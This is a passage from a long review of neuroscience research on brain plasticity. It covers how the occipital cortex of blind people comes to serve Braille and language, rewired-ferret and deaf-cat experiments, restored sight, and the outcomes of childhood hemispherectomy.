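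This is the most direct evidence that a blind person can depend on the occipital cortex for an everyday skill, and it agrees with the TMS results. But she is one patient, and strokes don't follow the borders between brain areas. Hers could have damaged fibers passing through the occipital lobes on their way between touch and language areas. She lost the ability to read but kept her sense of touch, which doesn't show what the damaged tissue had contributed. It could have recognized patterns of dots or connected them to words.

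*Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* mentions a second case, of a middle-aged blind man who had trouble reading Braille while he was having visual hallucinations and recovered when they stopped. If he used his visual cortex to read, abnormal activity there could explain the trouble, but the illness that caused the hallucinations could also have affected other parts of his brain.

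Electrodes placed directly on the brain can record activity much more precisely than a scanner, and surgeons can also use them to stimulate small patches of cortex. Opportunities to do this in blind people are rare. *Brain Mapping in a Patient with Congenital Blindness* (Roland, Hacker and colleagues, 2013) describes a 33-year-old woman with severe epilepsy who had been blind since infancy. In fMRI scans before her operation, every language task activated large parts of her occipital cortex, especially on the left. Surgeons then implanted a grid of 48 electrodes and some additional strips. They chose the positions to plan a safe operation, not to test whether she needed her visual cortex for language.

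### Does the visual cortex explain finer touch?

Sadato (2005) describes a long dispute over whether blind people have a better sense of touch than sighted people. If they do, additional help from the visual cortex might be the reason. In one of the better-controlled tests, Goldreich and Kanics (2003) used an automated machine to press ridged surfaces against people's fingertips and asked them which way the ridges ran. Blind people did better than sighted people, and their advantage did not depend on how well they read Braille, how much they had seen as children or whether they could still perceive light.

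Braille practice therefore can't be the whole explanation. But blind people also rely on their fingers for many other things, so tactile practice in general could still account for the difference. To separate the effects of practice from those of blindness, the comparison would need sighted people with a similar amount of training.

The results also don't fit well with the idea that the visual cortex is responsible. Several of its responses are stronger in people who lost their sight early, so one might expect them to have better touch. This argument isn't decisive, because most comparisons of early and late blindness concern language and hearing. Changes in touch cortex could also improve acuity. Touch test scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations, so researchers would have to measure acuity and touch cortex in the same people, or disrupt each area during the test.

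The blindfold experiment gives another reason to distinguish Braille skill from the visual cortex's role in it. A day after the blindfolds came off, TMS over the occipital cortex no longer disrupted the volunteers' Braille performance, yet they seemed to have kept the skill. The researchers suggest that the lasting part of the learning may have taken place elsewhere in the brain.

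## Whether visual cortex in blindness gains a new function or only a new input

The experiments with magnetic pulses suggest that the visual cortex helps people born blind with Braille and language, but they can't show how. The area may do for touch and sound what it would otherwise have done for sight, or it may have acquired a function unrelated to seeing. The second possibility would be much stronger evidence that cortex can change its role.

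### The accounts and their predictions

On the task-specific account, each area has a task, such as identifying shapes or tracking motion, and performs it on signals from whichever sense supplies them. Xiao and colleagues give two reasons why the task might survive blindness. An area's local circuits may suit one kind of information, whichever sense it comes from. Its long-range connections, which are partly under genetic control, link it to other areas that need this information. Area MT, for instance, responds to moving objects in sighted people and to moving sounds and touches in blind people.

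Marina Bedny's pluripotency hypothesis, the subject of *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017), holds that the input a cortical area receives during development determines which of many unrelated functions it acquires. Signals from the eyes dominate the visual cortex in a sighted child, but if a child is born blind, signals from the frontal and parietal areas that handle language, number and mental control may dominate instead. The visual cortex would then take on some of those functions.

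Even this hypothesis treats connectivity as a limit. A research proposal listed on Grantome, a database of grants, states that experience and connectivity together determine an area's input. A newer version, the connectivity-constrained experience-dependent account, puts more weight on connectivity. It holds that infant cortex is flexible, but that an area can only acquire functions whose signals reach it along existing connections.

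The task-specific account predicts that blind people's visual areas prefer the same kinds of information as sighted people's and have similar connections. The pluripotency hypothesis predicts responses that resemble no visual task, stronger links to frontal and parietal networks, and larger changes in people who lost their sight early. The newer version makes much the same predictions, so scans of blind adults alone can hardly distinguish it from the original.

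### Where the old task seems to survive

The evidence for the task-specific account is strongest in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, which helps sighted people recognize objects, faces and places. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment that used the sounds of different categories of natural objects. For each pair of categories, researchers measured how well a program could use activity in this region to tell the two apart. The pattern of similarities in blind listeners was close to the pattern in sighted people who saw the same categories. Sighted people who heard the sounds showed a pattern less similar to the visual one.

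The program could also extract some information about the sounds from visual cortex in sighted listeners. Makin and Krakauer take this as a sign that sighted people already have the capacity and that blindness only strengthens it. Touch gives similar results. When blind people felt molds of hands and other objects, a region that responds to the sight of body parts responded more strongly to the hands.

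The evidence from connections is much the same for faces. Researchers built models that use the connections of a person's fusiform face area to predict where in that area the response to faces will be strongest. Models built from sighted people's scans worked for blind people, and vice versa.

However, a similar preference does not guarantee a similar computation. Xiao and colleagues give the example of the visual word form area, which processes the appearance of words in sighted people but may process their sound or meaning in blind people. The area would still prefer words and connect to the language network, so it could look unchanged on a scan even if its computation were different.

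### Responses with no visual counterpart

Language and arithmetic are harder for the task-specific account to explain. Working out the grammar of a sentence doesn't involve analysing shape, motion or location, whichever sense is used to take in the words. If the visual cortex of blind people processes grammar, it has gained a new function.

The evidence that visual cortex gains a new function in blindness is open to dispute because the experiments do not separate the content of a task from its difficulty. Xiao and colleagues point out that the two usual designs err in opposite directions. Researchers who compare sentences with sums may mistake a difference in effort for a difference in content. Comparing hard problems with easy ones identifies areas that respond to effort, but it would miss any difference in how those areas process sentences and sums.

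Makin and Krakauer think that such confounds, together with unmasking, can explain the activity in V1. Xiao and colleagues reply that unmasking doesn't seem sufficient.

Even if V1 (the primary visual cortex) responds to grammar in blind people, it may not have gained a new function. Frontal language areas might already send V1 a faint signal that increases with the complexity of a sentence, and blindness might only amplify it. V1 would then respond to grammar without computing anything about it. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that V1 produces information its inputs lack, and scans of overall activity don't test that.

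Makin and Krakauer's explanation requires sighted people to have suitable inputs to visual cortex, and there is some evidence that they do. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that tracer studies in sighted primates have found direct connections from auditory areas to the parts of V1 that serve peripheral vision. Speech may also activate V1 in sighted people. *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals* attributes the language responses in blindness to Hebbian learning, which needs no new kind of plasticity. However, the connections from auditory areas may not carry information about grammar.

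*Resting state functional connectivity in early blind humans* notes that blind people who lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged their occipital cortex did not develop aphasia (a loss of language) for speech. This is evidence against the claim that the visual cortex has become a full language area. It may assist with spoken language while the usual language areas can work without it, which would also fit the small effect of magnetic pulses on finding verbs.

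### Connections in adults and newborns

Both accounts make predictions about connections, which researchers usually test with resting-state functional connectivity. They scan people who aren't doing a task and measure how closely activity in two areas rises and falls together. A high correlation doesn't prove that fibers link the two areas directly, because a third area could be driving both.

In sighted people, V1 and its neighbors each contain a map of the visual field, and connections between these areas link corresponding points on the maps. Striem-Amit, Ovadia-Caro and colleagues (2015), in *Functional connectivity of visual cortex in the blind follows retinotopic organization principles*, reported that connections in blind people follow the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues cite similar results in people born without eyes. The layout evidently develops without visual experience and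 persists through decades of other use.

Over longer distances, however, visual cortex is more weakly coupled with the areas for touch and hearing in blind people than in sighted people, and more strongly coupled with the frontal lobe. *Prevalence of increases in functional connectivity in visual, somatosensory and language areas* found that in people born blind, five visual areas were more strongly coupled with Broca's area, a frontal language area. Patches of visual cortex that respond to language are coupled most strongly with frontal language areas, and patches that respond to arithmetic are coupled most strongly with areas that handle number.

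The weaker links between visual cortex and the areas for touch and hearing don't fit well with the simplest version of the task-specific account, in which another sense replaces vision as the main input. But signals from those senses may reach visual cortex indirectly, and the strength of these links at rest may differ from their strength during a task.

The visual cortex's strong coupling with the frontal lobe in blind adults seems to be present from early infancy rather than caused by blindness. In *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults with 475 infants about two weeks old. In the sighted adults, the visual areas beyond V1 were more strongly coupled with touch, movement and hearing areas than with prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The blind adults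 showed the reverse, and the infants resembled them. The infants' overall connectivity pattern correlated at 0.72 with that of the blind adults and at 0.52 with that of the sighted adults.

So at least part of the frontal coupling in blindness may be present in infancy and persist because vision never changes it. The result for V1 was less clear, since the infants fell between the two adult groups. Some infants had been born early and had up to almost 20 weeks of visual experience, but this made no detectable difference, so a few weeks of vision are apparently not enough to change the coupling.

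Tian and colleagues also found changes that blindness itself seems to cause. In blind adults, visual cortex was coupled mainly with the frontal lobe on its own side of the brain, whereas infants were closer to sighted adults in this respect. The specific coupling between language patches and frontal language areas appears weakly in sighted adults and more strongly in blind ones, but it was missing at birth. In infants, all the visual regions they examined were coupled more strongly with frontal areas for number and for resolving conflicts between responses than with frontal language areas.

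These results best fit the connectivity-constrained account. General links with the frontal lobe exist from the start, and experience determines how strong and how specific they become. The main caution is that the researchers located the language and number areas in adults, and the same coordinates may not correspond to the same areas in a two-week-old.

Scans of the brain's wiring have not shown new long-distance pathways that would explain the change. They mostly show losses, such as smaller and less orderly fiber tracts from the eyes to the visual cortex. The broad pattern of connections between the thalamus and the cortex is largely unchanged. Bock and Fine (2014), in *Anatomical and functional plasticity in early blind individuals*, caution that comparisons between small groups may lack the statistical power to detect changes in the wiring between cortical areas.

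The two accounts may each be right about different parts of the visual cortex. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *The Development of Visual Areas Depends Differently on Visual Experience*, found thicker cortex than usual in the early visual areas of people born blind, but not in the higher ones. Connections follow the same gradient, with the higher areas toward the front of the visual system most alike in blind and sighted people. V1 differs more between the groups and also varies more from one blind person to another, in patterns that remained stable over about two years. The strength of its link with the left frontal lobe correlated with years of education. That could mean that experience other than vision shapes V1 in blind people, although a correlation can't show which came first.

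### Early and late blindness

Many comparisons support the prediction that early blindness causes larger changes than later blindness. Xiao and colleagues report that people born blind have stronger or more differentiated responses to speech, arithmetic and natural sounds than people who lost their sight as adults. V1 is also more strongly coupled with the left frontal language region in people born blind.

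But early blindness also produces clearer responses to the location and motion of sounds, which the task-specific account explains well. So a larger effect in early blindness doesn't favor either account. It may only mean that young circuits are easier to alter, whether they gain a new function or only a new input.

In some cases the age of onset makes little difference. The fusiform cortex can come to respond to the identity of voices in people who lost their sight later in life, and early and late blindness have similar effects on how ventral visual cortex distinguishes categories of sound. Areas for arithmetic and language become more strongly coupled with frontal and parietal areas in both groups, although the increase is larger in people born blind. *Neuroplasticity*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, limits large-scale cross-modal change to people who lacked a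 sense from birth, which now looks too strict.

The late-onset cases also count against pluripotency as a general explanation. Someone who goes blind at 40 has a visual cortex that has already specialized. If it soon responds to voices or Braille, it is more plausible that existing connections grew stronger than that an unspecialized area was acquiring its first function.

### Ferrets with rewired auditory cortex

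Researchers have to infer what input the visual cortex receives in blind people, but Mriganka Sur and colleagues could choose the input to the auditory cortex in the rewired ferrets described earlier. As *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains, surgeons damage one of the normal midbrain targets of the fibers from the eyes soon after birth and cut the auditory thalamus off from the ears. The fibers then grow into the auditory thalamus. The surgery leaves the cortex untouched, so the auditory cortex receives its usual connections from the thalamus, but they carry visual signals.

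Normal auditory cortex arranges its neurons along a single dimension, by the pitch they prefer. In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that rewired auditory cortex instead had a two-dimensional map of the visual field. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, measured how closely the rewired area resembled V1. Its neurons were as sharply tuned to the orientation of lines as those in V1, but they formed a cruder map. V1 has about 4.5 "pinwheels" (points around which all the preferred orientations fan out) per square millimeter, while the rewired cortex had only 1.1.

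The wiring within the area had changed too. A tracer injected at one spot revealed connections to an average of 12 separate patches in both V1 and the rewired area, compared with 4 in normal auditory cortex. The patches in the rewired area were larger and less regularly spaced than those in V1. Input had changed the local circuits considerably, but they still differed from those in visual cortex.

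To find out how the ferrets used these signals, researchers rewired one side of the brain and left the other normal. The ferrets learned to go left for a light shown to the normal side and right for a sound. The researchers then showed a light to the rewired side, where the signal would reach the auditory cortex. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the ferrets should have gone right if activity there always registered as sound, but they went left.

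Mind Hacks concludes that the ferrets experienced the light as visual. Their choice shows only that they classified it with other lights, which doesn't reveal how they experienced it. Still, activity in auditory cortex evidently doesn't have to count as hearing. The lesion test described earlier also makes it hard to doubt that the rewired area mattered.

Whether the area performed a new computation is harder to settle, because Makin and Krakauer object that detecting a light is a generic operation. The ferrets could do somewhat more than that, since they could use the rewired pathway to distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, which requires spatial detail, though they saw less sharply than with normal vision. This still doesn't show that they used the orientation map. A better test would reward them for distinguishing horizontal from vertical lines and then remove the rewired cortex.

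Even the visual input may not have been wholly new. Some neurons in the auditory cortex of ordinary ferrets respond to visual stimuli, according to *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex*, although Sharma and colleagues could not evoke a visual signal there when they imaged larger patches in two normal animals. The rewired cortex also became worse at processing the sound signals it still received, according to a Georgia State University summary of later work in the laboratory of Sarah Pallas, who helped run the behavioral experiment.

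The ferret surgery has no obvious equivalent in human blindness. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* points out that the thalamus rewires in animals whose path from eye to brain was disrupted while it was still forming. In humans that path is much more developed at birth, and a scanning study of people born blind found no response to other senses in the visual thalamus. The ferret experiments show what a young cortex can do with a different input, but they don't establish whether a blind child's visual cortex receives one.

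### Cooling the auditory cortex of deaf cats

Deaf cats offer a closer parallel to blindness, because their sensory inputs have not been surgically rerouted. Some white cats are born deaf and otherwise behave normally. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment in which three of these cats and three hearing cats took a long series of visual tests. The deaf cats did better on only two, locating objects at the far edge of vision and detecting motion.

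The researchers then cooled parts of the auditory cortex to switch them off temporarily. Cooling an area that normally helps to locate sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage in locating objects. Cooling a different area, also involved in locating sounds, removed their advantage in detecting motion. In both cases, the deaf cats' performance fell to the level of hearing cats, whose own vision was unaffected by the cooling.

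In a second experiment, three cats deafened eight days after birth located objects by sight no better than hearing cats. But when researchers cooled another sound-locating area on one side of the brain, the deaf cats almost completely lost the ability to locate objects on the opposite side. The same cooling impaired the hearing cats' ability to locate sounds but left their vision intact.

This strongly supports the task-specific account, because the auditory areas were still used to locate things, but by vision instead of hearing. What the auditory cortex gained was limited, however. Cooling a visual area abolished visual localization in both deaf and hearing cats, so the auditory areas could not replace it. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no significant effect on vision.

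Makin and Krakauer emphasize continuity with the normal brain, since hearing cats already have some neurons in the sound-locating area that respond to visual stimuli, and deaf cats just have more of them. That difference doesn't quite explain the second experiment, in which deaf cats depended on an area that hearing cats could do without. In the deaf cats, the rest of the brain had come to rely on that area for vision. That would satisfy the requirement that a change matter for behavior, but not the requirement that it involve a new computation.

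Each experiment used only a few animals, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain. Experiments on cats also can't test the most radical claim about blindness, that visual cortex can take on grammar or arithmetic, because cats have neither.

### Restored sight and hearing

If a brain area has switched to another function, restoring its original input should achieve little, at least until the area changes back. Surgery on children born with dense cataracts, which cloud the lens and block useful vision, comes close to testing this. Makin and Krakauer report that children as old as 12 can perceive some visual information immediately after surgeons remove the cataracts. The children are even susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal lines look different in length because they lie across converging rails.

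The children may have had some useful visual input all along, because a cataract can let light through without allowing a clear image. Makin and Krakauer respond by citing a study in which fish developed working visual circuits without any neural activity. Because the study was in fish, it is only indirect evidence about children.

Recordings from the auditory cortex of deaf cats avoid that problem. Researchers gave cochlear implants to adult cats that had been born deaf and to hearing cats, and recorded from the area that had supported the deaf cats' better motion detection. Its responses to the implant were about the same in both groups. A few neurons in the deaf cats still responded to visual stimuli, but many more responded to the implant.

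These cases are good evidence against a complete takeover but weaker evidence against sharing, because the same tissue could keep its circuits for the missing sense while also contributing to something else. The visual layout that persists in people born without eyes makes this plausible for blindness too. The cortex also shows signs of not working entirely normally after its input is restored. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* found that, in people born blind who later gained sight, sounds dampened the visual cortex's first response to what they saw.

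## What one hemisphere can do after the other is removed

A blind person's visual cortex has lost its usual input, but the tissue is still there. In some children with severe epilepsy, surgeons remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere, so abilities that depended on it can come back only through the other hemisphere or through deeper structures that survive. Many of these children go on to talk, read and walk, but they also have permanent losses. Disease had usually been altering their brains long before the operation.

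### The operation and the people who have it

Surgeons consider this operation when drugs have failed, most or all seizures start in one badly damaged hemisphere, and the other hemisphere appears healthy. The usual causes include a stroke around birth, malformations such as hemimegalencephaly (abnormal growth of one hemisphere), and Rasmussen's encephalitis, in which inflammation gradually destroys one hemisphere (Schijns, Delev and colleagues, 2024, *Functional hemispheric disconnection procedures for chronic epilepsy*). Rasmussen's encephalitis affects about 2.4 people in 10 million (Ronne, Khoshnood and Santoro, 2026, *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis*).

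Friedrich Goltz, who opposed localization in the 1881 debate, removed large parts of dogs' brains to see how the animals would behave. In 1928, Walter Dandy reported on five people from whom he had removed a hemisphere to treat tumors. In 1950, a surgeon in South Africa named Krynauw described the first series of epilepsy patients to have the operation, 12 people of whom the oldest was 21.

Early surgeons removed the hemisphere, which is what "hemispherectomy" literally means. Many patients developed hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, sometimes ten or more years later. Theodore Rasmussen's team in Montreal therefore began leaving part of the hemisphere in place and cutting its connections to the rest of the brain. Most surgeons now perform a hemispherotomy, which disconnects the hemisphere but removes little tissue. Researchers often use "hemispherectomy" for both operations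 because both leave the patient with one working hemisphere.

Most patients are children, although adults made up 13 percent of cases at one German center. *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery* reports that the operation stops seizures in 73 percent of patients. Schijns and colleagues report a rate of over 90 percent among patients whose epilepsy was caused by a stroke around birth.

### Recognizing words and faces

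In adults, damage to the underside of the left hemisphere often takes away the ability to read, while similar damage on the right often makes faces hard to recognize. If the hemispheres were preprogrammed for these jobs, a child without a left hemisphere should never learn to read, and one without a right hemisphere should never learn to tell faces apart.

Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested word and face recognition by showing pairs of words or faces to people who had undergone a hemispherectomy in childhood and to matched controls. UPMC's *Word and Face Recognition can be Adequately Supported with Half a Brain* (2022) reports that the patients judged the differences correctly more than 80 percent of the time. Neuroscience News' *Word and Face Recognition Can Be Adequately Supported With Half a Brain* reports a gap of less than 10 percent between patients and controls. It made little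 difference which hemisphere the patients had lost.

One of the researchers, interviewed in Pitt Med's *Overheard*, calls it shocking that people with 50 percent of a brain score about 80 percent. But the percentages aren't comparable, because someone guessing whether two faces differ would be right about half the time. Medical Xpress' *Adults who, as children, had half their brain removed* (2022) gives an average of 96 percent, apparently for the controls. If the controls made errors on 4 percent of trials, a patient who scored eight points lower made errors on 12 percent, three times as many.

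In a second experiment, the words and faces appeared off to one side. Signals from each side of the view go first to the opposite hemisphere. The patients did as well as the controls when a word appeared on the left or a face on the right. In most people, these positions send the item first to the hemisphere that is weaker at recognizing it. A lone hemisphere could therefore do as well as the weaker hemisphere normally does. Latent capacity might explain this without any new function.

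Normal responses in the remaining visual cortex do not guarantee normal recognition. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* (Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues, 2024) examined nine patients who had lost part of the recognition areas on one side in childhood, and compared them with 12 patients whose surgery had spared those areas and 21 healthy people. The researchers measured repetition suppression, the drop in a region's response when the same picture is repeated. If a region responds less to one repeated face than to a series of different faces, its neurons must be distinguishing between individual faces.

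The preserved hemisphere showed normal repetition suppression and responded to faces, objects and words with normal strength. The nine patients were still less accurate than the controls with faces and objects, though not with words. Granovetter and colleagues conclude that normal recognition needs both hemispheres. A scan could also miss subtle faults in the preserved hemisphere, but their statistical tests supported the absence of a difference rather than just failing to find one.

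### Language after surgery on the left or right

Children can have normal verbal comprehension years after surgeons remove the left hemisphere, on which language usually depends. Varadkar and Tisdall (2016), in *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, summarize a Paris study of six children who had left-sided surgery between the ages of 4.1 and 8.4. Four had developed aphasia before the operation. The children's verbal comprehension scores became normal over the 3 to 8.3 years after surgery.

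But their recovery was uneven. They remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words, producing statements and listing words from a category, and they had trouble with tasks that required attention to the sounds within words. Tests of comprehension alone would not have revealed these deficits.

Whether surgery on the left hemisphere harms language more than surgery on the right depends on the disease. *Surgical Treatment of Pediatric Epileptic Encephalopathies* describes a review of 43 children in which the side of surgery didn't predict language overall. Among children whose disease began after a period of normal development, those who lost the hemisphere not dominant for language did better. The reason for the difference may be that a child with a malformed left hemisphere develops language on the right from the start, and so loses less language when surgeons remove the left.

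Younger brains also don't always recover better. *Language representation and presurgical language mapping in pediatric epilepsy* cites evidence that language becomes less able to relocate after age five. Yet in the review of 43 children, earlier surgery didn't generally lead to better language, and the cause of the epilepsy was the best predictor of language outcome. Age at surgery mattered only for children with acquired disease in the right hemisphere, who recovered better if they were older.

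Age at surgery can be a poor guide to the age at which the brain had to adapt. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes six adults who illustrate this. The table gives the adults' scores on two parts of a standard intelligence test, for which the population average is 100.

| Hemisphere lost | Cause | Age at surgery | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual organization |
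|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left | Stroke around birth | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| Right | Malformed cortex | 3 months | 91 | 72 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 11 years | 118 | 86 |

The two people who lost the left hemisphere had average or slightly better verbal scores. They had surgery at six and eight, but their strokes had happened around birth, so language had years to develop in the right hemisphere before surgery. The person with the earliest surgery had the lowest score on both measures, and the one with the latest surgery had the highest verbal score. Six people are too few to show that later surgery is better, particularly since they had different diseases.

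### Walking and using the hand

Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite side of the body, so losing one leaves the opposite arm and leg weak. Most people who could walk before the operation can still walk afterward, according to *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery*, but they lose any fine motor skill in the opposite hand and foot. Surgeons generally offer the operation only to people who have already lost useful control of that hand, so hand function may be stable after surgery only because it was already poor.

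The difference between walking and finger control fits the layout of the motor pathways. Most fibers from motor cortex to the spinal cord cross to the opposite side, but some stay on the same side, and other routes through the brainstem reach both sides of the body. The remaining hemisphere can use these routes to help control the trunk, hips and shoulders on its own side, and circuits in the spinal cord contribute to the rhythm of walking. Independent finger movements depend much more on the crossed fibers from the missing hemisphere. Krynauw discussed possible same-side control of movement as early as 1950.

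*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization* says that patients regain at least some movement and sensation, and that earlier studies found only minimal plastic changes in how the remaining hemisphere controls movement. This roughly fits recovery through pathways that existed before surgery. The paper also says that motor and sensory functions can transfer to the remaining hemisphere, but that transfer, too, could use existing connections between the hemisphere and the same side of the body.

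Much of what patients can do with their hands is compensation. *Differential functional reorganization of ventral and dorsal visual pathways following childhood hemispherectomy* (Ayzenberg, Granovetter and colleagues, 2023) studied eight patients, all with weakness on one side. They could write and use cutlery with the good hand, which their remaining hemisphere had controlled all along.

Touch also recovers incompletely. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* reports that human patients become less sensitive to touch, pain and temperature on the affected side and find it harder to tell where they were touched. The face and leg keep more sensation than the forearm and hand.

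### The missing half of the visual field

All eight of Ayzenberg's patients were blind in the half of their visual field opposite the missing hemisphere. They had to turn their eyes or head to see things on that side. Like using the good hand, this is an effective workaround, but it doesn't restore the lost vision.

Halbertsma, Haak and Cornelissen (2019), in *Stimulus- and Neural-Referred Visual Receptive Field Properties following Hemispherectomy*, looked for signs that the remaining visual cortex had begun to cover the blind half of the visual field. Their patient was a 16-year-old girl whose left hemisphere had been removed at age three because of Rasmussen's encephalitis. The operation greatly affected her speech at first, but she had since become bilingual. She was still completely blind in her right visual field.

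The researchers showed her moving bars and worked out which part of her field of view activated each point in her visual cortex. They also used scans taken at rest to estimate how activity in the other visual areas related to activity in V1. The center of vision occupied more of her cortex than usual, and individual points responded to smaller parts of the view. Activity in the other visual areas was linked to larger patches of V1 than usual. But the researchers found no large-scale reorganization, even though a change that let her cortex cover the blind half of her view would have helped her.

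They suggest that the visual system can no longer reorganize on that scale by the age of three. One patient isn't enough to establish a cutoff, although other researchers have reported responses to both halves of the view in people born without one hemisphere. A simpler explanation for her blindness is that her eyes still detected light from the right, but the fibers carrying those signals normally led to the hemisphere that surgeons had removed. Unless some of those fibers reached the other hemisphere, the remaining cortex received no signals from the right half of the view.

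The small changes in her visual cortex are also hard to interpret. Halbertsma and colleagues note that the changes could come from reorganization or from feedback that would normally be masked by signals from the missing hemisphere.

### Spatial skills and crowding

Early surgery doesn't guarantee that spatial skills will move to the other hemisphere. Smith and Young (2026), in *Growing up without a right hemisphere*, followed a boy who had lost his right hemisphere at six months. He then went a long period without seizures, which should have given his left hemisphere a good chance to adapt. Yet tests at ages six and ten found that he was still impaired at visuospatial tasks, which involve judging or working with shapes and positions. Smith and Young conclude that the left hemisphere has only a limited capacity to take on these skills.

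Losing the left hemisphere can also impair spatial skills. Researchers call this crowding, because language may take up right-hemisphere capacity that spatial skills would normally use. Both of Kliemann's patients without a left hemisphere scored lower on perceptual organization than on verbal comprehension, which is consistent with crowding. But the four patients without a right hemisphere also scored lower on perceptual organization, three of them by a wide margin.

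The results from all six patients suggest that language does comparatively well whichever hemisphere remains. However, this kind of perceptual test often includes a timed task of arranging blocks. A weak hand and the loss of half the visual field could make that task harder even for someone with good spatial reasoning.

### Two visual pathways in one hemisphere

The ventral visual pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain, helps identify objects, words and faces. The dorsal pathway, which runs toward the top, handles spatial relations and guides action. Ayzenberg and colleagues compared the two pathways in 44 controls and eight patients, four missing the left hemisphere and four missing the right. They measured responses to words, faces, tools and the overall shape of objects, each of which usually activates one hemisphere more than the other.

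The main question was whether the "other" hemisphere would respond as strongly as the one that normally leads. The table shows how many patients had responses within or above the normal range for the leading hemisphere. The last column gives the same count, from the same data, for patients who had kept the hemisphere that normally leads.

| Stimulus | Usual hemisphere | Pathway | Patients with only the other hemisphere | Patients with only the usual hemisphere |
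|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Words | Left | Ventral | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Faces | Right | Ventral | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Tools | Left | Dorsal | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Overall shape | Right | Dorsal | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Ayzenberg and colleagues conclude that the ventral pathway reorganizes more readily than the dorsal pathway, perhaps because the dorsal pathway matures earlier and has less time to adapt. Because they tested both pathways in the same people, differences between patients in disease or age at surgery can't explain why one pathway did better.

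But as the last column shows, responses to tools and overall shape were usually weak even in patients who had kept the hemisphere that normally leads. A failure to move to the other side can't explain the weak responses in these patients. The disease, the surgery or the loss of signals from the other hemisphere may have weakened dorsal responses more generally. The weak responses also didn't cause obvious difficulties with using tools or seeing shapes, so they may be a poor measure of ability.

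The results for faces may reflect a capacity that the left hemisphere already had. Only a third of the controls had a clearly stronger response to faces on the right than was typical on the left, but two-thirds had a clearly stronger response to words on the left than was typical on the right. Two patients without a left hemisphere responded to words more strongly on the right than controls did. This is better evidence that the right hemisphere had changed, although the stronger response could still come from an existing capacity rather than a new computation.

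### Typical networks with stronger links between them

Kliemann and colleagues used resting-state scans of their six patients to examine seven brain networks, which are groups of areas whose activity rises and falls together. They compared each remaining hemisphere with the same hemisphere in six matched controls and in a database of 1,482 people.

The usual networks were present, and the connections within them were about as strong as in the controls, so losing half the cortex had evidently not forced the other half into a completely different layout. Connections between networks were stronger than normal. Their average strength was above the 95th percentile of the large comparison group in four patients and above the 90th in a fifth.

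It's less clear that the extra connections help. In *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection*, Maallo, Granovetter and colleagues (2020) read Kliemann's paper as suggesting that the connections might compensate for cognitive impairments. But the two patients with the most atypical connections had the lowest perceptual scores, 72 and 74. Kliemann's team also suggested that more typical connectivity is a sign of more successful compensation (cited in *Functional connectivity after hemispherectomy*), which fits these scores better. With so few patients, either interpretation is tentative.

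Links between brain networks can also strengthen after surgery in adulthood. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, scanned a middle-aged man six years after doctors disconnected one hemisphere because of a massive stroke. The links between all seven networks were stronger than in 20 controls.

Scans of disconnected hemispheres are a more serious problem for the idea that the extra links compensate for the loss. *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere* reports that typical networks persist in a hemisphere surgically cut off from the rest of the brain. Links between networks were stronger there than in the connected hemisphere or in healthy people. An isolated hemisphere can't contribute to a patient's behavior, so the presence of the usual networks, or of stronger links between them, doesn't prove that they are useful.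 Disconnection itself may cause some of the increase.

Maallo and colleagues found a different change in nine children, two of whom had had a hemispherectomy. Positive correlations between areas were largely normal, but negative correlations between networks, in which activity in one network tends to fall as activity in another rises, were stronger than in controls. The researchers suggest that functions were competing for limited space and that the negative correlations helped keep them separate. The children looked at pictures during the scans, and the researchers analyzed positive and negative correlations separately, so the results aren't directly comparable with Kliemann's.

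### A thinner right hemisphere

How the remaining hemisphere differs in structure from a normal one may also depend on which hemisphere it is. *Morphometrics of the preserved post-surgical hemisphere in pediatric drug-resistant epilepsy* (Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues, 2026) compared the preserved hemisphere in 32 patients with the same hemisphere in 51 controls. Patients who had kept the right hemisphere had thinner cortex than controls in 15 of 34 regions, while those who had kept the left had no detectable thinning. Both groups had less white matter, the tissue made up mostly of nerve fibers, than controls.

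Many of the affected areas were in the frontal and temporal lobes, and the researchers suggest that language had moved there from the damaged left hemisphere. That is possible, but they didn't compare the measurements with language scores, and it isn't obvious why taking on language should make cortex thinner. When they compared the two patient groups directly, thickness differed significantly in only three regions.

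Only eight of the 32 patients had surgery on a whole hemisphere. The others lost smaller areas, in some cases through laser treatment. The researchers scanned most patients only after surgery, so they couldn't tell whether the thinning had come before it.

### Separating the effects of surgery and disease

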